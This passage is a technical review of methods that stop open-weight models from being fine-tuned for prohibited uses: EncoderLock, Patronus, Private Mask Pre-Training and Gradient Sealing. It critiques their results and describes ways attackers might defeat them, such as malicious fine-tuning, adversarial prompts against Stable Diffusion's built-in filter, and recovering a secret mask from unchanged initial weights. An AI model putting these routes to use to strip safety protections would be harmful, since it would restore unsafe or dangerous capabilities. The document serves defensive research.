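Nothing in SOPHON's objective rewards a model that other people can still adapt, so a developer who blocks the classification of faces by race may also spoil the model for someone building a drowsy-driver detector. Someone who wants to recognise crop diseases might notice no difference, or might find the damaged features worse than random weights. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the protected model, an unprotected copy and a network with random weights on the same permitted task. The result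 is hard to predict, but if the protected model did no better than the random one, legitimate users would gain nothing from the published weights for that task.

Later designs treat these users in different ways, and some of their developers did test permitted training.

### Leaving the encoder open for other pictures

An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into features, which a smaller classifier uses to work out the answer. Some companies keep their encoder private and sell access to it. A customer sends in pictures, gets the features back and trains a classifier on them, which researchers call probing. *Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes EncoderLock, which is meant to make probing fail for a prohibited kind of picture and work for everything else. Ding and colleagues presented it at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025.

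EncoderLock addresses an easier problem than SOPHON because its attacker cannot see or change the encoder's weights. Training only a new last layer is also the weakest of the attacks used against SOPHON.

EncoderLock changes very few weights. In each round, the defender compares how strongly each weight affects the loss on prohibited pictures and on original ones, and picks the 100 weights with the highest ratio. Training then adjusts only the weights picked so far, to lower

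L_original + log(1 + α · L_original / L_prohibited)

with α set to 1,000. The second term falls towards zero as the prohibited loss grows, and its pull weakens along the way, so it doesn't make training diverge as raising cross-entropy did for SOPHON. Next, the defender trains a fresh classifier on the encoder's new features, and the following round works against that classifier. After at most 100 rounds, EncoderLock has changed no more than 10,000 weights, in one case out of 133 million.

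This version needs labelled pictures from the prohibited domain. Another version uses unlabelled pictures and blurs the differences between their features. A third needs only a description. A language model writes prompts for the prohibited theme, an image generator turns them into 1,000 pictures, and the defender trains on those. Ding and colleagues tested all three on an encoder that had to keep recognising ImageNette's classes but not types of military vehicle:

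| What the defender had | Military vehicles | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 60.6 | 96.6 |
| Labelled pictures | 11.5 | 94.2 |
| Unlabelled pictures | 18.3 | 93.4 |
| Generated pictures | 23.7 | 92.9 |

The version with generated pictures depended heavily on the prompts. Accuracy on military vehicles was 41.8% with prompts written by hand and 38.6% with the first prompts from the language model. It dropped to 23.7% only after the defender made the prompts more varied.

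Changing the classifier's design did not help attackers. On one pair of digit datasets, Ding and colleagues tried sixteen designs with one to four layers, and none exceeded 17.89% accuracy on the prohibited digits, which came from the USPS collection of handwritten postcodes. Zeros make up 17.89% of the USPS test set, so most of these classifiers probably labelled every digit "0".

#### What happened to permitted tasks

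Ding and colleagues also trained classifiers for domains that were neither original nor prohibited. After they blocked military vehicles, accuracy fell slightly on ordinary vehicles and animals, and more on weapons from a video game. Heat maps of the pictures suggest that the unprotected encoder relied on a tank's gun barrel to recognise it and that the protected one no longer did, which also made it worse at telling guns apart.

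The digit datasets show much larger side effects. These are some of the accuracies on permitted digits:

| Original | Prohibited | Permitted | Unprotected | EncoderLock, labelled | EncoderLock, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | USPS | MNIST | 95.3 | 12.0 | 94.2 |
| SVHN | USPS | Synthetic digits | 97.0 | 84.8 | 96.9 |
| MNIST | USPS | Synthetic digits | 69.6 | 14.5 | 43.1 |
| USPS | Synthetic digits | MNIST | 97.7 | 96.8 | 88.0 |
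| USPS | MNIST on coloured backgrounds | Synthetic digits | 87.1 | 60.9 | 31.9 |

With labelled data, EncoderLock lowered a legitimate user's accuracy by more than ten points in 17 of the 27 combinations that Ding and colleagues report. These are harsh tests, because a permitted set of handwritten digits is very similar to a prohibited one. But it is also hard for a developer to predict which users will be affected. Blocking USPS digits ruined the SVHN encoder for MNIST and barely affected the MNIST-on-colour encoder, which still reached 98.8% on MNIST.

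EncoderLock was weaker on a larger encoder, a vision transformer that Facebook had published. It cut accuracy on STL from 73.5% to 10.5%, but on MNIST only from 92.1% to 47.6%. Ding and colleagues did not test an attacker who fine-tunes the encoder itself, which anyone who downloads it could do. Because EncoderLock changes so few weights, full fine-tuning might quickly undo its effect. EncoderLock is therefore a defence for companies that keep their weights private, and there is no evidence yet that it would help developers who publish them.

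### Keeping harmless pictures intact

*Patronus* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which shares four of SOPHON's seven authors, applies the same approach to Stable Diffusion. It is meant to replace the removable safety filter with one built into the weights.

In Stable Diffusion, a diffusion module turns the prompt into a compact code, and a decoder turns the code into pixels. Patronus retrains the decoder to output something close to a blank picture when the code describes unsafe content, and to decode everything else as before. The decoder never receives the prompt, so disguising the prompt doesn't help an attacker much. Before any fine-tuning, three collections of adversarial prompts succeeded 1% to 3% of the time against Patronus, compared with 40% to 85% against the original model.

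The defender then hardens the decoder and the diffusion module with SOPHON's method, simulating 20 fine-tuning steps per round with the same first-order shortcut. For the diffusion module, the defender uses SOPHON's denial-of-service loss, which drives the predicted noise to zero. SOPHON's developers had to set the balance between suppression and repair by hand. Patronus improves on this by computing the gradient of each goal in every round and weighting the gradients so that their sum is as short as possible. A small step along that sum should not make either goal worse.

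#### What the fine-tuning tests measure

In the main test, the attacker fine-tuned the diffusion module on 200 captioned unsafe pictures. Xinfeng Li and colleagues measured the CLIP score, an automatic rating of how well a picture matches its prompt. Patronus stayed at about 17.5 throughout, close to the 15 to 16 that a black picture gets. SafeGen, an earlier defence, reached 34.2 within ten steps.

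Most of the other tests report the attacker's training loss, which is only an indirect measure of what the pictures show. In one, where the attacker used LoRA on the diffusion module, the loss stayed above 1.0, which is no better than predicting no noise at all. But some of the attacks were still making progress when the tests ended. With Adam, the decoder's loss fell from 0.409 to 0.032 in 40 steps, then to 0.019 by step 50. The researchers consider 0.019 too high for usable unsafe pictures, since an ordinary decoder has a loss of about 0.003, but they didn't test whether more steps would lower it further.

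The Patronus paper reports that the whole system began to fail, occasionally producing unsafe pictures, when it was fine-tuned with more than 2,000 pictures and 500 steps. The paper describes this as ten times the data and 25 times the computing that the older defences withstood. It is still a very small attack, a tenth as long as SOPHON's standard test. With the default settings, the defender simulates 60,000 fine-tuning steps to build a protection that starts to fail after 500.

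The abstract of the Patronus paper published in 2026 makes a weaker claim than the preprint, which said that malicious fine-tuning would not compromise the model. The published abstract says that Patronus improves resistance to the attacks the researchers evaluated, and notes that the stress tests report optimisation losses.

For harmless prompts, the protected model's pictures scored almost the same as the original's on two standard measures of image quality, and the decoder wrongly blocked about 1% of them. That is a good result for people who only want to generate pictures, but many others fine-tune Stable Diffusion to add a style, a product or their own face, and Xinfeng Li and colleagues didn't test whether they still could. Those users normally train the diffusion module, which Patronus hardens, so Patronus leaves the same gap as SOPHON.

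### Fine-tuning only with a secret mask

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* introduced Private Mask Pre-Training in February 2026. This method makes fine-tuning harder for everyone except users the developer approved. The developer doesn't need to name a restricted domain but has to apply the method from the start of pretraining.

After 500 warm-up steps, the developer selects the 70% of weights with the largest gradients and lists them in a mask. Only these weights change for the rest of pretraining. The other 30% stay frozen at their random starting values, though the network still uses them. The developer then publishes all the weights but keeps the mask secret. An approved user receives the mask and fine-tunes only the selected weights. Anyone who fine-tunes without the mask also changes the frozen weights, and the rest of the network has come to depend on their exact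 values.

#### The proposition and a gap in it

The paper supports this with a proposition about a single fine-tuning step. It assumes that pretraining has found the best marked weights for the given frozen ones, that the pretraining loss is nearly flat along the marked weights, and that it curves upwards along the frozen ones. For a small enough learning rate η, the conclusion is

expected L_pre after the step ≥ L_pre before the step + c · η²

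for some positive c, as long as the step moves the frozen weights.

L_pre is the loss on the pretraining data. When it rises, the model performs worse on that data but may still learn the new task, so an attacker who only wants the new task may not mind.

The assumptions also don't imply the conclusion. Suppose the loss is ½a², where a is a frozen weight that starts at 1. The loss is flat along the marked weights and curves upwards along a, as the proposition requires. One further step of training on the pretraining data, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves a to 0.9 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.405. The proof sketch includes a term of unknown sign from the gradient along the frozen weights, but then relies on the curvature alone, even though the gradient term is larger for small steps. The conclusion would need a further assumption, such as that the frozen weights start where this gradient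 is zero, which is rarely true of random values.

#### The TinyLlama results

The researchers pretrained two versions of a 1.1-billion-weight model with TinyLlama's design, one with the mask and one without, and fine-tuned both on GLUE, a collection of English language tasks. These are some of the accuracies, where full fine-tuning means updating every weight without the mask:

| Task | Unprotected, before | Protected, before | Unprotected, full fine-tuning | Protected, full fine-tuning |
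|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 36.8 | 32.8 | 71.2 | 59.5 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 50.7 | 50.8 | 83.1 | 76.0 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 50.6 | 50.7 | 79.4 | 63.8 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 36.8 | 38.7 | 86.5 | 78.2 |

The protected model did worse on every GLUE task after fine-tuning, and the gap persists in charts covering three learning rates and longer training. But "non-fine-tunable" is a strong name for this, since unauthorised fine-tuning still raised the protected model's accuracy on MNLI by 27 points, compared with 34 for the unprotected one. The attacker kept nearly 80% of the usual gain on MNLI, SST-2 and QQP, and a little under half on QNLI. The researchers didn't fine-tune a network with random weights for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the pretraining advantage the mask removed.

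The "before" columns don't support the paper's conclusion that the mask preserves the model's abilities. Neither model did measurably better than guessing, which gives 33% on MNLI and 50% on the other three tasks, so there was no measurable ability to preserve. On another task, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, the unprotected model scored 31.62%, exactly what it would get by always answering "no". Pretraining was very short, at about 164 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with roughly three trillion for the original TinyLlama.

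#### Approved users and people who guess the mask

Approved users did as well as unauthorised ones or better, but the researchers say the mask only partly makes up for the damage. So even approved users may get worse results than they would from an ordinary model. Honest users without approval are in the same position as attackers, which makes the method more like a licence check than a safety measure. Any approved user could also leak the mask.

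The researchers considered an attacker who tries to infer the mask from the gradients. They plotted gradient sizes for marked and frozen weights, found that the two groups overlap, and argued that an outsider couldn't separate them without knowing the distributions in advance. They didn't run such an attack. The plot also leaves out gradients close to zero, which an attacker might use to identify frozen weights, since the caption says most of them belong to that group.

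An attacker may also be able to find the mask without using gradients. Frozen weights keep their exact starting values, so anyone who could reproduce the random initialisation could work out the mask by checking which published weights are unchanged. The developer would have to keep the random seed as secret as the mask, which the paper doesn't discuss.

### Blocking one subject and leaving other training open

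Li, Wang and colleagues (September 2026), a different team from the one that tested IMMA and CLAMP, try to stop a language model from learning one forbidden subject while leaving it able to learn others. Their paper, *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, has the most direct test of legitimate fine-tuning among these designs.

The method uses the gates inside a language model. A gate takes a number u and outputs u · σ(u), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Any gradient flowing back through the gate is multiplied by the slope of this function at u. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0, about −0.05 at u = −4 and about −0.001 at u = −9. If forbidden text makes u very negative, training on that text hardly changes the weights that feed into the gate.

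In Gradient Sealing, the defender first fine-tunes a throwaway copy of the model on sample forbidden data and records which gates become more active. The defender then trains the original weights to push the inputs of those gates below a threshold on forbidden text, suppress forbidden answers, and preserve normal ones. The method needs only this one short trial run, whereas SOPHON simulates thousands of attacks.

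Kemou Li and colleagues show with a small example why suppressing answers isn't enough. In it, the forbidden score is w · u and w = 0, so the model gives no forbidden output whatever the value of u. One step of training with learning rate η raises the score by η if u = 1, but only by 0.01η if u = 0.1. Two models that behave identically on release can therefore learn at very different speeds. But in this example an attacker could cancel the difference by raising the learning rate a hundredfold. Rosati and colleagues raised the same objection to flat landscapes.

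#### How well the sealing works

Most of the tests use TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. The model starts with no knowledge of 20 forbidden authors. The defender has ten facts about each author, and the attacker fine-tunes on ten others. Extraction strength then measures how much of each answer, counting back from the end, the model predicts without a mistake. The researchers measure it on the attacker's own training examples, so it shows how well the model has memorised them. These are the scores in per cent after five epochs:

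| Model | No defence | Defender has different facts | Defender has the attacker's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 16.3 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 19.4 | 19.9 | 9.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 19.6 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen, 2 billion | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 26.4 | 21.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen, 9 billion | 90.9 | 92.9 | 45.1 |

The defence had a large effect when the defender had the attacker's exact data (last column), but a real defender rarely would. With different facts about the same authors, the benefit was small, and on two models the protected version memorised slightly more than the unprotected one. The attack clearly succeeded only on the largest Qwen model, where the defence made no useful difference.

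#### Honest fine-tuning followed by an attack

Kemou Li and colleagues fine-tuned three protected models on economics for two epochs. Each model's final loss was within 0.005 of its unprotected counterpart's. The two Llama models also came within half a percentage point of the unprotected ones on economics questions. The Qwen model's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 64.1%, but the unprotected version's also fell, from 65.2% to 64.4%. Honest users therefore lost almost nothing when the subject was far removed from the forbidden one. Fine-tuning on permitted authors would be a harder case.

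The next attack was on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model after its economics training. After ten epochs, extraction strength was 5.06% with the defence and 6.50% without it.

This advantage of 1.4 points is very small, and the attack behind it barely worked on any model. The unprotected model scored 6.0% before it was trained on any forbidden facts, and a direct attack raised that only to 6.9%. A model can score 5% on a twenty-token answer by getting only the last token right, and that token might be a full stop. Both models had learned almost nothing, so the comparison can't show whether protection survives legitimate fine-tuning when the attack is serious.

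The defence didn't slow learning in this setting either. Under direct attack, the protected model's score rose by 2.0 points, from 3.4% to 5.4%, while the unprotected model's rose by 0.9. The protected model finished lower because it started lower. The researchers point out that their results don't establish slower learning. Consistent with this, probes showed that ten epochs of attack undid about 70% of the reduction in the gates' average slope.

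The learning rate probably explains why the attack was so weak. The attacker trained this model at 0.000001, a tenth of the rate the honest user had just used on it. Kemou Li and colleagues had chosen the attack rate for each model separately, using its unprotected version, and they used the higher rate on the 9-billion-weight model. Repeating the experiment at the honest user's rate would be easy and much more informative. It would also need several runs, because the published figures come from one.

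The method also lowered scores when the model already had dangerous knowledge. After 125 steps of retraining on biology, a protected 7-billion-weight model scored 34.1% on the WMDP questions, against 65.4% for an unprotected one. But a model treated with RMU, an ordinary unlearning method without sealing, scored 34.8%. Attacks on other unlearned models have brought biology scores back above 60%, so this retraining may also have been too mild to show a difference between the methods.

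### Who may fine-tune and what the developer must know

| Design | Who can fine-tune for permitted tasks | Test of permitted training | What the developer needs in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPHON | Anyone, in principle | None | Labelled restricted data |
| EncoderLock | Anyone who trains a classifier on the features | Yes, with some large losses | Prohibited pictures, or a description of them |
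| Patronus | Anyone, in principle | None | Unsafe pictures |
| Private Mask Pre-Training | Holders of the mask | Yes, with partial recovery | Nothing about the task, but control of pretraining |
| Gradient Sealing | Anyone | Yes, with almost no loss on economics | Sample forbidden data |

A developer who can specify the prohibited domain can try to leave other uses unaffected, but this works only to the extent that the network represents the two separately. EncoderLock's digit results show that a permitted task can suffer badly when it resembles the prohibited one. Private Mask Pre-Training doesn't require the developer to predict misuse, but a hospital without the mask faces the same restrictions as a criminal without it. Neither approach suits a developer who wants anyone to be able to adapt the model and can't list the harmful uses beforehand.

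Of the defences, Gradient Sealing interferes least with legitimate users, but it also has the least evidence of stopping unauthorised ones. It left training on economics almost unaffected, but it failed in the one TOFU test where the attacker trained on different facts from the defender's and memorised most of the material.

All the attack results given here for EncoderLock, Patronus, Private Mask Pre-Training and Gradient Sealing come from their own developers. Independent tests of SOPHON, TAR and IMMA found serious weaknesses that the original papers had missed or understated, but those tests did not include these four newer designs. The figures for the newer designs are therefore probably closer to a best case than to what a determined attacker would face.
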